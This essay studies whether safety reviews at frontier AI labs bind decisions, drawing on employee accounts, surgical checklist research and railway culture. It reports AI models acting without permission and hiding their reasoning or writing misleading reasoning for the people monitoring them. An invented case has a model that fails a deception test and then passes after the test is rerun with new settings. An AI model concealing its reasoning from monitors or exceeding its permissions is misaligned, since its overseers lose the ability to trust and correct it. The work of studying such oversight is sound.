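An observer would need to know who uses the nickname, and in front of whom, to tell what it means. It probably marks belonging if people say it to Amodei's face and newcomers pick it up as they settle in. Detachment is more likely if people use it only in private and stop talking when a manager walks past. Amodei has complained about the name cheerfully on a podcast, which suggests that it is fairly safe to use. The observer should also check whether the people who make the joke later quote the talk to settle an argument.

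Topics that nobody jokes about may be more revealing. If employees laugh freely about the founder's prophetic manner but go quiet when someone jokes about whether the company should be building these models at all, the group is protecting the second subject.

### An awkward pause at lunch

Vendrov describes a quiet moment of this sort at lunch. Someone said they were all at Anthropic because they were worried about x-risk (existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster). Vendrov's teammate disagreed and said some of them thought the technology was "really cool" and wanted to build cool things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

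The simplest interpretation is that the group had an accepted reason for being there and the teammate gave a different one. The norm seems to have been real but mild, since nobody scolded the teammate or demanded an explanation. It was also a norm about motives, and someone who builds models because they are cool may test them as carefully as someone who loses sleep over them. Talking about shared worries for an hour at lunch doesn't delay a release either.

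The wording gives this interpretation only weak support, because Vendrov says he is giving the gist of conversations from memory. In his account the teammate starts with "Well I dunno", as if aware of contradicting the expected answer. Researchers who study recorded conversations have found that people tend to agree at once but delay disagreement with a pause or a word like "well". But Vendrov may have added the hesitation himself, and the pause could also have come from the first speaker's embarrassment at having spoken for everyone. Notes made that afternoon would have helped, and so would knowing whether the teammate ever said such a thing again.

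### Doubts that lost every argument

By his second month, Vendrov had doubts of his own. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic should deploy its models for the public good, but found that others had mostly decided already. The company was pursuing uses such as automated customer support to earn money for training bigger models. He also couldn't see how its approach to alignment would keep working as models improved. But he writes, "I swallow my doubts". He thought his colleagues were brilliant, considered the leadership "very responsive to criticism", and knew that he tended to like his own grand theories too much.

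In December a friend at the opera told Vendrov he was obviously unhappy. He agreed, but he couldn't win any of the arguments at work, so he decided he needed better arguments. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested working more hours to fit them in. Vendrov put his worries in his journal. At two in the morning he shared one with a stranger on Twitter, who told him to talk to a friend. He called the friend, and afterwards thought about reporting that call to Anthropic's security team.

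He kept quiet because his company took arguments seriously and he kept losing them. Nobody in this account threatened him. Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem on the night before Challenger's launch. They felt they had to prove that the shuttle would fail, but they had only a strong suspicion and incomplete data. An organization that accepts only well-supported objections will make fewer silly mistakes, but it may hear about a new danger late, once somebody has the evidence.

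A staff survey would probably have missed all this. Asked whether leaders welcomed criticism, Vendrov could honestly have answered yes.

His experience is better evidence about silence than about safety, because he doubted the value of the work and the personality Anthropic was giving its models, and he doesn't describe a dangerous release that he failed to oppose. His colleagues' arguments may also have been right. He says that the memoir covers one person in a junior role between October 2022 and May 2023, that he altered identifying details, and that he knows very little about the company as a whole. He chose emotional scenes partly because they don't violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, so discussions of actual models are the most likely to be missing. On the same day as the memoir, he published *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, in which he argues that the company seeks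 power while needing to look good. That view may have made him remember the awkward lunches better than the pleasant ones.

### A protest the bosses signed

Open dissent has conventions too. People gather signatures for letters, and people who resign tend to thank their colleagues before they criticize the company. As with ceremonies, participants learn from these conventions what they can safely say.

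In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Its website listed 1,171 signatures, and Fortune (2026) reported that the count later passed 1,300. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the technology.

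Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter described in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), so it was not the staff revolt it resembles. Stan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, and that it did not call for anyone to slow down now. The signers addressed Washington and demanded nothing from their employers. For most of them, signing would have carried very little risk.

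Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to slow a "deadly race" to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He also said the statement helped create common knowledge. That is a good argument for it, because an engineer who privately favors a slowdown may assume she is alone until she sees that 1,171 people signed.

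Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. The incidents would probably have led to some pause even without the letter. A fieldworker could ask who signed before the executives did, and who declined, to learn how much courage signing the letter took.

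### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 7, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on the early stage of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." He said many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but told him privately that they were afraid. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of putting their heads down.

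Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares. Somebody who mainly wanted money would have waited, so the timing is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. He still held shares in OpenAI, though he had criticized both companies. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His account is therefore much better evidence of the mood inside the company than of any particular decision.

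The public response from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was more informative than the post itself. Newton (2026) describes it in *The AI safety vibe shift* and discloses that his own fiancé works at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He had issued similar warnings for years, and he kept his job.

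So an Anthropic employee could say, without breaking any norm, that AI might cause human extinction. Coxon's colleagues discussed this possibility at lunch, though it shocked millions of readers. Hubinger disagreed with Coxon on one point, writing that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". His reply suggests that Coxon's offense was to deny that the company was acting responsibly, although one post can't show how his other colleagues felt.

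Mrinank Sharma's earlier departure was gentler. In February 2026 he published a letter in *Why I Left Anthropic*, where he began by thanking his colleagues and listing what had inspired him, and he announced a period of silence. According to Newton, he was distressed about the pace of AI progress and Anthropic's part in it, and left to study poetry. Coxon resigned over similar worries but, unlike Sharma, asked the people who stayed to act.

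### Anonymous fears about unreleased models

By November some employees were taking their objections to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. An Anthropic mathematician had used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sources said some advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profits first.

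Two dozen sources are enough to show that a serious argument was under way, but not how many employees took each side, since the companies have thousands of staff and some of the sources worked elsewhere. People who talk to a reporter may have given up on internal channels, or may be using the press to strengthen their position in a debate that is still open.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a model is harmless until customers can use it. The spokesperson also said that the company had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. That delay came before the article, so the publicity didn't cause it, but worried employees may have.

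### Correction or relief

When a lab tolerates criticism, the criticism might improve its decisions, or it might make people feel better while the decisions stand. The anthropologist Max Gluckman made the classic case for the second possibility in the 1950s, writing about ceremonies in southern Africa in which subjects insulted their king, or women behaved with a freedom that men usually denied them. He called these rituals of rebellion and argued that they strengthened the social order by giving people a safe time to express resentment. He thought this worked only where people objected to whoever held power but still accepted the institution. Other anthropologists later disputed his reading of the songs and ceremonies, so his idea is best treated as a hypothesis.

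| What to look at | If criticism corrects decisions | If criticism only relieves tension |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | People object while there is time to change the plan | People object afterwards, or about AI in general |
| Leaders' answer | They change the plan or say what evidence would change it | They praise the objector's honesty and go ahead |
| The objector's later career | Keeps a say in releases | Stays popular but loses influence, or leaves |
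| The next similar case | Starts from a new rule or a better test | Brings the same objection again |

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public example of correction, because its researchers objected to a specific model while there was still time to stop it. The July letter fits Gluckman's theory better, because the leaders joined in and nobody had to change their plans that day. Coxon's post doesn't fit the theory well, since he attacked the race itself and left.

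Vendrov's remark that leaders were responsive to criticism fits either column, because leaders can be responsive by answering an objection well. They will also be right to reject many objections, since a lab that gave in to every one would never release anything, including better safeguards. A count of rejected objections therefore proves little unless someone also assesses how good the objections were.

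A company may accept correction on everything except its main strategy. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, suggests something like this about Anthropic, where he worked for almost two years and led a research infrastructure team. He credits it with real sacrifices, including its use of outside evaluators and the delay it announced in November. But he was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind. If he is right, the disputes to study are those in which someone asked the company to give up some of its lead. The November delay may be such a case, and it would be useful to know who first proposed it and how long they had been asking for it.

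### The people who leave

Much of what outsiders know about dissent comes from former employees, who are a biased sample. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 100 of them have serious doubts. In a year, 10 of the doubters and 18 of the other 900 leave. Of those who leave, five doubters and one other person publish essays about leaving. Five of the six accounts would be critical, though only one employee in ten had serious doubts. If half the staff had doubts and everyone behaved the same way, nearly all the accounts would be critical, so the two situations would look similar to readers.

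Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic and that he recognized the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after leaving. He may well see more clearly now, but his view may also reflect the three months he had spent in hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. A person who has given up a good job also has a reason to find fault with it. Former employees' accounts can be biased in the company's favor too, since confidentiality agreements or shares they still own may lead them to hold back.

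People joining a lab have the opposite problem. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was taking a job there and disclosed that he had first shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff, though he spoke only for himself. Employees who seriously considered resigning but stayed would be a useful comparison, but they almost never publish anything. A researcher already at the lab could interview them while they were still deciding, before they had a decision to defend.

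## Whether safety rituals work where outcomes can be counted

Interviews like these could show whether employees feel able to object, but not whether their objections prevent harm. AI labs have had too few disasters for researchers to measure that effect. The surgical checklist that the World Health Organization introduced in 2008 is probably the best available test of whether a safety ritual saves lives. Surgical teams read it aloud, and thousands of hospitals adopted it within a few years. Patients die after operations often enough for researchers to compare death rates before and after hospitals adopt it.

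### Three pauses in an operation

The surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud during three pauses. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes what happens at each pause.

The sign-in takes place before anesthesia, with at least a nurse and an anesthetist present. They confirm aloud who the patient is, which operation the patient has agreed to, and that someone has marked the right place on the body. They also check for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding, and make sure the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working.

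At the time-out, just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the difficult steps and how much blood the patient may lose, and the anesthetists and nurses raise their own concerns. If the operation calls for antibiotics, the team also confirms that the patient has had them within the past hour. At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the team has accounted for every needle, sponge and instrument.

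Many of the checklist's items would help even if nobody found them meaningful. Antibiotics, for example, work even if the nurse asks about them only out of routine. Introducing yourself to people you worked with yesterday is much closer to pure ritual, but supporters hope it makes people readier to speak up later. *Checking In On The Checklist*, published by the safe-surgery charity Lifebox, describes the checklist as empowering staff "who have traditionally been voiceless."

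### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

Haynes and colleagues tried the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards, all within a year. The share of patients who died in the hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a serious complication fell from 11% to 7%. Teams completed all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, such as counting sponges, for 34% of patients before the change and 57% after it.

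Fewer than 100 patients died in the study, so its figures for complications are more reliable than those for deaths. Results from two of the hospitals, identified only by number, suggest the checklist may have helped in more than one way.

| Share of patients, before and after | Hospital 1 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any serious complication | 11.6% to 7.0% | 21.4% to 5.5% |
| Infected wound | 4.0% to 2.0% | 20.5% to 3.6% |
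| Antibiotics given properly | 98.1% to 96.9% | 29.8% to 96.2% |
| All six steps completed | 94.1% to 94.2% | 0% to 0% |

At Hospital 5, in a poorer country, nearly all of the improvement came from fewer infections, and far more patients were getting antibiotics on time. A manager could perhaps have achieved much of this by moving the antibiotics into the operating room, without having staff introduce themselves. Hospital 1, in a rich country, was already doing almost everything the researchers measured, but its complications still fell by about 40%. Better conversation within teams could explain this, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before. But the researchers could not measure how well teams carried out the introductions and briefings, and something else may have changed at Hospital 1 that year.

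Ontario provided a much larger test. From July 2010, the province made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after. The study covered 101 hospitals, with 109,341 procedures before adoption and 106,370 after. Deaths within 30 days or during the hospital stay fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010 on.

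These results almost rule out an effect in Ontario as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but the odds of death could still have fallen by up to about a fifth. If the small difference in death rates was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, and most hospitals would think that worth a few minutes of talk.

### Scotland, South Carolina and the problem of everything else

Later studies of whole health systems were more encouraging. Researchers examined 6.8 million hospital admissions for surgery in Scotland between 2000 and 2014, a period when the death rate fell from 0.76% to 0.46%. The rate hardly changed before hospitals introduced the checklist and fell fastest while they were introducing it. The researchers associated the checklist with a reduction of about 37%. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar trend, so generally better hospital care is an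 unlikely explanation. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program, and other parts of that program may explain some of the decline.

South Carolina invited all of its hospitals to join a voluntary program with twelve steps, according to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares the 14 hospitals that finished the program with 44 others. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the hospitals that finished and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers put the gap at 22%.

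The two groups had similar trends before the program, which makes the comparison stronger than a before-and-after study. But a hospital that finishes twelve voluntary steps probably has leaders who care about safety and enough staff to act on it, and it might have improved with some other program. More than a quarter of the gap also came from a rise in deaths at the other hospitals.

In nearly all of this research, it is hard to separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of what came with it. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local leader and the support of its administration. The researchers told these leaders where their hospitals were falling short, provided a training video and visited every site. Urbach and colleagues point out that other studies with large effects either added extensive team training or used a much longer checklist that covered the patient's whole stay.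 Ontario didn't require formal team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals had some kind of educational program or special effort. Some training is evidently not enough, but the Ontario study can't show what was missing.

Surgery tends to get safer over time, which should make the checklist look more effective than it is. This is a smaller problem for the Ontario result than for the positive ones. Random assignment would deal with it properly, but *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) included only two randomized trials among the 25 studies it reviewed. A Norwegian trial published in 2015 introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

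The studies suggest that the checklist does some good where people put effort into it, and that halving deaths was exceptional. Asking what the list would achieve without leadership or training may not make much sense, since teams learn to read it properly through them. A government order to use a checklist by a certain date can't make surgeons listen to the answers.

### What teams did when they ticked the boxes

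Ontario hospitals themselves reported that 98% of operations included the checklist. Often an operating-room nurse decided whether the team had completed it. A team that rushed through the items while the surgeon washed his hands could count the same as one that stopped and talked.

*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) used video to study 212 operations on blood vessels at one hospital. Staff recorded completing 95.5% of the time-out items on average, but people watching the recordings saw them complete 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out, and less thorough when they did. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Danish researchers report a similar gap in 45 gynecological operations, where records showed 89% of items completed and video showed 47%.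 On average, about three-quarters of the people in the room paused.

Both studies are small and took place in single hospitals, and a summary of the Belgian one appears on the website of the company that sells the video system. Still, missed whispers could explain such a wide gap only if there were many of them. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) notes that in ordinary audits the person who reports on the checklist also belongs to the team and may feel pressure to report good results. *Beyond compliance* (Habtie, Feleke and colleagues, 2025) reviews how completely teams use the checklist and recommends continuous monitoring. That advice is sensible only if the monitor watches the team, because checking the forms more often would mostly improve how teams fill them in.

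When video shows that a team skipped an item, an ethnographer can often find out why. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods, 2013) draws on 39 interviews and 112 hours of observation in two British hospitals and one in sub-Saharan Africa, which the paper calls Mbile. The British teams used the checklist in every operation the researchers saw, and read it aloud. But some people kept preparing equipment during the time-out, and one anesthetist refused to give his name because he thought it was ridiculous. In another operation, someone remembered the sign-out only after the surgeon had left the room.

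At Mbile, a nurse usually filled in the form alone. During one operation, while the specimen was still inside the patient, a nurse recorded that the team had labeled it correctly. Staff always ticked the box for team introductions but never introduced themselves. They also always ticked the box for marking where to operate, although the hospital had no surgical markers.

Conditions at Mbile make it hard to blame the nurses. The hospital had too few pulse oximeters for the number of operations, unreliable electricity, and shifts of up to 36 hours. One staff member pointed out that patients would have died if the hospital had canceled every operation that lacked an oximeter. Staff also worried that an honest form could get them into legal or professional trouble. The hospital had trained its surgeons separately from everyone else, and many surgeons didn't believe in the checklist. The ticks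 protected the nurses from blame but created false evidence that someone had made the checks, which could be more dangerous than having no form.

The researchers' presence also increased use of the checklist. Mbile's staff used it in only a few operations when the observation began and in every one by the last two days, but they did not fill it in any more completely. Someone who only counted forms at the end would have wrongly reported a great success.

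In the British hospitals, some staff said the pause made communication more equal. One anesthetist described teamwork with "no hierarchy", and another said the checklist was about people respecting one another. These accounts are encouraging, but anesthetists are fairly senior, and a student nurse would be a better judge of whether the hierarchy had gone. Aveling and colleagues concluded that introducing the checklist does not automatically improve communication, and that hierarchy remained a major barrier in all three hospitals.

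*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covers 300 studies, only 38% of which gave any description of how teams completed the checklist. In those that did, the benefits were clearer for communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than for complications and deaths. Pausing for the checklist therefore probably helps some people speak, but it is less certain that what they say usually changes what happens to the patient.

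The checklist's supporters know about box-ticking. Medical Xpress (2017) quotes Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped design it, as saying that checklists won't reduce deaths if teams "treat them as just ticking a box." This is probably true, but it also makes the checklist hard to fault, since supporters can always blame a disappointing result on poor use. The claim becomes testable if someone rates how well each team performs the pauses before anyone knows what happened to the patients. Research at a Dutch hospital, which Urbach and colleagues describe, shows why such ratings are needed. Patients whose teams completed the whole checklist were much less likely to die than patients before its introduction, and those whose teams skipped it were more likely to die. But some teams may well have skipped the checklist because their patient was already dying and they had no time for it.

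### Train drivers who quote the rule book

Governments and managers introduced the surgical checklist and then tried to get staff to follow it. British train drivers, by contrast, seem to use safety rules to restrain their managers. *The eyes and ears of the railway* (Fisher and Chung, 2026) draws on 46 interviews with drivers, their managers and company directors.

The drivers work for private companies that can face fines for delays. When something goes wrong, the company's control room staff often press the driver to keep going. Signalers, who direct the trains, work for Network Rail, a separate public body where fines are less of a concern.

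One driver said that when control tells him to continue despite a fault, he quotes the rule book and asks whether control is instructing him to break it. Nine times out of ten, he said, control goes away to make a phone call. In London, the doors of another driver's train opened on the wrong side, and control told him to set off anyway. He called the signaler, who agreed with him, and they took the train out of service. A third driver refused to leave a station because a woman on the platform was threatening to jump in front of the train. Control called him every ten minutes, and he got home at three in the morning.

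Drivers learn much of this from one another. They stay in touch after moving to other companies, teach newcomers, and pass on sayings such as "when you're late, you go slower". They also have small rituals to keep their attention on the track. Some describe aloud what they are doing as they drive. One opens the cab door when something distracts him and shuts it again to tell himself that he is back at work. Drivers are usually alone when they do these things, so they have nobody to impress.

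Britain's railways had the best overall safety figures in Europe in official statistics published in 2022, but it is hard to say how much the drivers' culture contributed, because trains also have devices that stop them if the driver doesn't respond, and the industry has detailed regulation. Fisher and Chung did not compare Britain with a country whose drivers give in more easily. They also rely mostly on the drivers' own accounts of disputes, which tend to favor the drivers.

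The culture also has a drawback, because a close-knit group can learn a lot about a danger without telling the people who could pay to remove it. One driver said that drivers share their mistakes with each other but are "not so keen" on sharing them with management. Other drivers, though, described reporting their own errors promptly, including one who had stopped with a carriage beyond the end of the platform.

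The drivers' working conditions also strongly support their courage. Most importantly, only the driver can make the train move. About 96% of drivers belong to the same union, and their jobs are secure and fairly well paid. An independent body, set up after the fatal 1999 crash at Ladbroke Grove, publishes the rule book, so the control room can't revise it during an argument.

An AI evaluator can quote a safety framework much as a driver quotes the rule book. But her employer probably wrote the framework, she is unlikely to have a union, and the company may be able to release the model without her. If a lab wanted its evaluators to behave more like these drivers, making a release impossible without an evaluator's approval would help more than talks about speaking up.

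### Conditions for an effective ritual

No study has tested each of the likely conditions separately, and some matter more in one setting than another. The table lists the conditions with the best support and what someone inside a lab could observe.

| Condition | Evidence from hospitals and railways | What an observer could look for in a lab |
|---|---|---|
| The ritual leads to an action that prevents harm | Infections fell where more patients got antibiotics on time | Whether a bad test result changes the model or its safeguards |
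| It takes place while people can still change the plan | Some nurses at Mbile ticked the early checks after surgery had begun | Whether the review comes before executives promise a launch date |
| The most powerful people take part | Experienced surgeons were less likely to begin the time-out | Whether senior managers attend, ask questions and wait for answers |
| Staff have the means to comply | Mbile lacked markers and oximeters | Whether evaluators get enough time, computing power and access to the final model |
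| People can safely record that they did not do something | Fear of blame encouraged misleading forms | Whether forms ever show a gap, and how managers treat the person who reported it |
| Someone below the top can stop the work | Drivers refused to move trains and called on signalers for support | Whether anyone has used this power, and what happened to them |

The first condition is the most important and the hardest to check. Surgeons knew from earlier trials that antibiotics prevent infections, so a nurse who made sure a patient got them was almost certainly doing some good. AI evaluators often don't know whether passing a test makes a model safer in use, so a lab could meet all the other conditions and still hold honest, well-attended reviews of the wrong danger. An observer can see that a failed test led engineers to retrain a model, but usually can't tell whether the retraining prevented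 a disaster.

The power to stop work can also be hard to observe, because a year may pass without anyone needing it. The other conditions are visible in ordinary weeks. For example, an observer could quickly find out whether the head of a product team stays for the whole review or leaves after the good news.

Counting disasters won't show whether a lab's ritual works, just as NASA's 24 safe flights didn't show that the shuttle was safe. If a lab releases 20 major models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, it has about an 82% chance of having none (0.99^20). A ritual that halved the risk of each release would be very valuable, but it would raise that chance only to about 90% (0.995^20).

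Labs can count smaller things, such as how many serious faults a review finds before release and how many turn up only afterwards. These faults are more like surgical complications than deaths, and they occur more often. The counts can also mislead, because a team that starts looking harder will find more faults even if its models are getting safer. A lab that judges its reviews only by how well people communicate has a bigger problem, because the surgical checklist's clearest benefits are in communication, and those benefits are the least informative about patient survival.

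Labs can check whether a safety procedure was followed more easily than hospitals can. Rennie and colleagues needed video to find out how fully teams were carrying out the checklist. A lab's computers can record when an evaluation ran, on which version of the model, and whether it finished, so someone with access could compare these records with the approval form without watching anyone.

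## How fieldwork could tell a binding practice from an empty one

Computer records can show that an evaluation was finished before anyone signed the approval form, but not what the signers would have done if the model had failed. Two researchers allowed into a frontier lab for a year, long enough to see several releases, could learn a lot about whether its safety practices bind anyone, provided they decided beforehand what would count as evidence.

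### Which decisions to study

The researchers should collect contested decisions, because ordinary ones reveal little about whether a practice binds. A decision counts as contested if a commitment applies to it, someone has reason to think the lab isn't meeting that commitment, and meeting it would have a drawback that people can name, such as a two-week delay or a lost customer.

When the doubt first appears, the researchers should write down the current plan, including the release date, the model version, its safeguards and who will have access. Otherwise a manager can later say, sincerely, that the date was always provisional. They should count the plan as changed only if one of these items changes, not if someone adds a slide or promises to look into the problem after launch.

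In some important cases there will be no objection to log, because evaluators kept their doubts to themselves, as Vendrov did at Anthropic. The researchers should therefore also pick some releases and internal deployments at random and ask the people who ran the tests what had worried them. Random selection would also keep the researchers from studying only famous cases such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which the lab knew outsiders were watching.

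### What each explanation predicts

| What to observe | If the practice binds | If it substitutes for safety | If it does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | A junior evaluator can, and her colleagues expect her to | Anyone can in theory, but people raise only points that the schedule can absorb | People object freely about some dangers and keep quiet about others |
| What happens next | Someone with authority has to answer before work continues | A manager thanks the objector and assigns the problem to a later meeting | Some kinds of objection get an answer and others get thanks |
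| Whether plans change | Sometimes, even when the change is expensive | The documents change, but the date and the model don't | Plans change when the cost is low or outsiders are watching |
| What people say afterwards | Private and public accounts give the same main reason, and staff cite the decision in the next dispute | The public account praises the process, while staff say privately that the outcome was never in doubt | The public account is accurate about the decisions it mentions and leaves out the rest |
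| Who pays | The company loses time or money, and the objector keeps her influence | The objector loses influence, or evaluators work weekends to protect the date | The company pays small costs, and objectors pay when the stakes are high |

The last column needs care, because "it does both" can explain almost any result. The researchers should say in advance where they expect the practice to bind. They might predict that evaluators can delay a model over concerns about biological weapons, for which the lab has a detailed standard, but not over concerns about how fast the lab is automating its own research. If objections on both subjects fail equally often, the prediction was wrong.

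Two outside experts who don't know what the lab decided should also rate how serious each objection was, since some will deserve to fail.

### Following one sentence through the company

The researchers could start with a single commitment and follow it from the text to a decision. OpenAI's rule for top-priority monitoring alerts would suit this well. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they have not dismissed the alert within 30 minutes. The researchers could talk to the people who wrote the rule and the engineers who turned it into instructions, then sit with whoever is on duty when an alert arrives at night. They would note whether "expects" had become "must" or "should consider" along the way, and whether the clock starts when the alert appears or when somebody opens it. This is the best way to find where a commitment gains or loses force, but it misses unwritten norms.

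In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Wu proposed an "ethnographic audit trail." Software already logs who changed which code and when. Wu wants a researcher inside the lab to keep a second log as the work happens, recording which alternatives people considered, who had a say and why they made their choice. Auditors who interview developers afterward tend to miss the rejected options.

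Wu tried this kind of observation from October to December 2023 at a foundation that trains and supports diplomats. Its small AI lab was building a system to summarize international conferences and answer questions about them. The lab's manager worried that the chatbot might quote a politician without accounting for whether he held office at the time, and so present a personal opinion as national policy. He treated this as a performance problem and never called it an ethical one. An auditor searching the lab's files for ethical concerns would have missed it, and a researcher studying a frontier lab could make the same mistake by listening only for the word "safety".

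The table shows what the two logs might contain for an invented case.

| Day | Software log | Researcher's log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model fails a deception test | The evaluator thinks the result is real; a colleague suspects the test |
| 3 | Someone reruns the test with new settings | A product manager asked for the rerun; the team also discussed retraining, which would take nine days |
| 4 | The model passes | The evaluator calls the new settings defensible but says she wouldn't have chosen them |
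| 6 | The approval form is complete | Nobody mentions the first run at the review |

The researcher's notes make it less likely that the team had fixed a faulty test, but they don't rule it out. A reader could easily conclude from the software log alone that the team had done so.

Wu's method was untested when he proposed it, and he admits that nobody could record the context of every small change. He was also a paid intern at the foundation and wrote some of the system's instructions for summarizing. A researcher who helped write a lab's evaluations could similarly end up studying her own work.

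### Working beside people who follow the rules

Researchers can shadow staff by doing the job themselves. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students joined a security operations center, where analysts investigate possible attacks on an organization's computers. They trained on its tools, worked regular shifts and handled the same alerts as the analysts, so they saw what people were unsure about before anyone had resolved it. In a frontier lab, researchers should shadow product staff as well as evaluators, because a product manager's calendar shows whether she has left any time to respond if a test fails.

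A study of road maintenance crews is a good model for observing what people do with a safety rule. For *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) attended crews' safety training and meetings at a large British company, rode in their trucks and joined them at lunch. A sign at the depot exit told drivers to fasten their seat belts. As drivers approached it, they moved as if to fasten their belts but left them undone.

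The company also had to limit how long its workers used vibrating tools each day, because too much exposure can cause a painful condition called vibration white finger. Some workers estimated their exposure at the end of the day, which let them finish jobs they should have left incomplete. Their timesheets would still have looked in order to an inspector. Managers ignored this because enforcing the limit would have meant rescheduling the work. Iszatt-White borrows the phrase "gambits of compliance" for such behavior, in which people show respect for a rule while doing whatever they think the job requires.

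One foreman got white finger after using a chainsaw to bring a late contract back on schedule. Nobody had told him to exceed the limit. His managers praised him for catching up, although they seem to have known that the site had only one trained saw operator, who could not have done that much work safely. A lab could put the same unspoken pressure on its evaluators. If a team finishes three weeks of testing in five days, the researcher should note whether the manager asks how they did it or just congratulates them.

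But breaking a rule can be the careful choice. The company made its workers wear hard hats on every site, even when they ran across three lanes of traffic to put out signs. Little was likely to fall on them there, and they had to hold on to their hats as they ran. The company eventually allowed exceptions. Iszatt-White argues that the crews' safety depended on constant attention to their surroundings as well as on compliance, and that worrying about being seen to comply could distract them. Similarly, an evaluator at an AI lab may leave a form unfinished because she is investigating a strange result, so the researchers shouldn't count every skipped step as a sign of an empty practice.

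The company's motto was "if it ain't safe, don't do it." A safety adviser supported it but pointed out that crews routinely crossed a fast road to place signs, which isn't safe. A human resources manager complained that people quoted the motto to get out of work they didn't want. In a lab where anyone may stop a release on safety grounds, fieldworkers could usefully record which refusals managers accept and what consequences each one has.

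Shadowing is the only one of these methods likely to catch a mimed seat belt, because people don't mention small workarounds they no longer notice. But being shadowed also affects what people do. A supervisor or safety officer went with Iszatt-White to the most dangerous sites. The workers called her a "young lady", though she was 45, and apologized for swearing in front of her. They may have hidden some violations from her and exaggerated others to please a sympathetic listener.

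### The meetings before the review

In *Theorizing disaster*, an account of how she studied the Challenger launch, Vaughan (2004) describes how NASA's reviews shrank as they moved up the hierarchy. At the lowest level, engineers argued for whole days over thick packets of charts. At the top level, the same material filled two pages and took ten minutes. Someone who saw only the last review would have watched an orderly meeting and heard almost nothing about the engineers' doubts.

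The researchers should sit in on the meetings where people prepare for a review, including the one where a manager asks an evaluator how strongly she plans to put her concern. After each meeting, they should write down what they expect the lab to decide. If they can nearly always tell a week early that a release will go ahead, the review only ratifies a decision already made. The process as a whole may still be binding, because the team may have fixed the problem properly at an earlier stage. The researchers can find out whether it did only by attending those earlier meetings.

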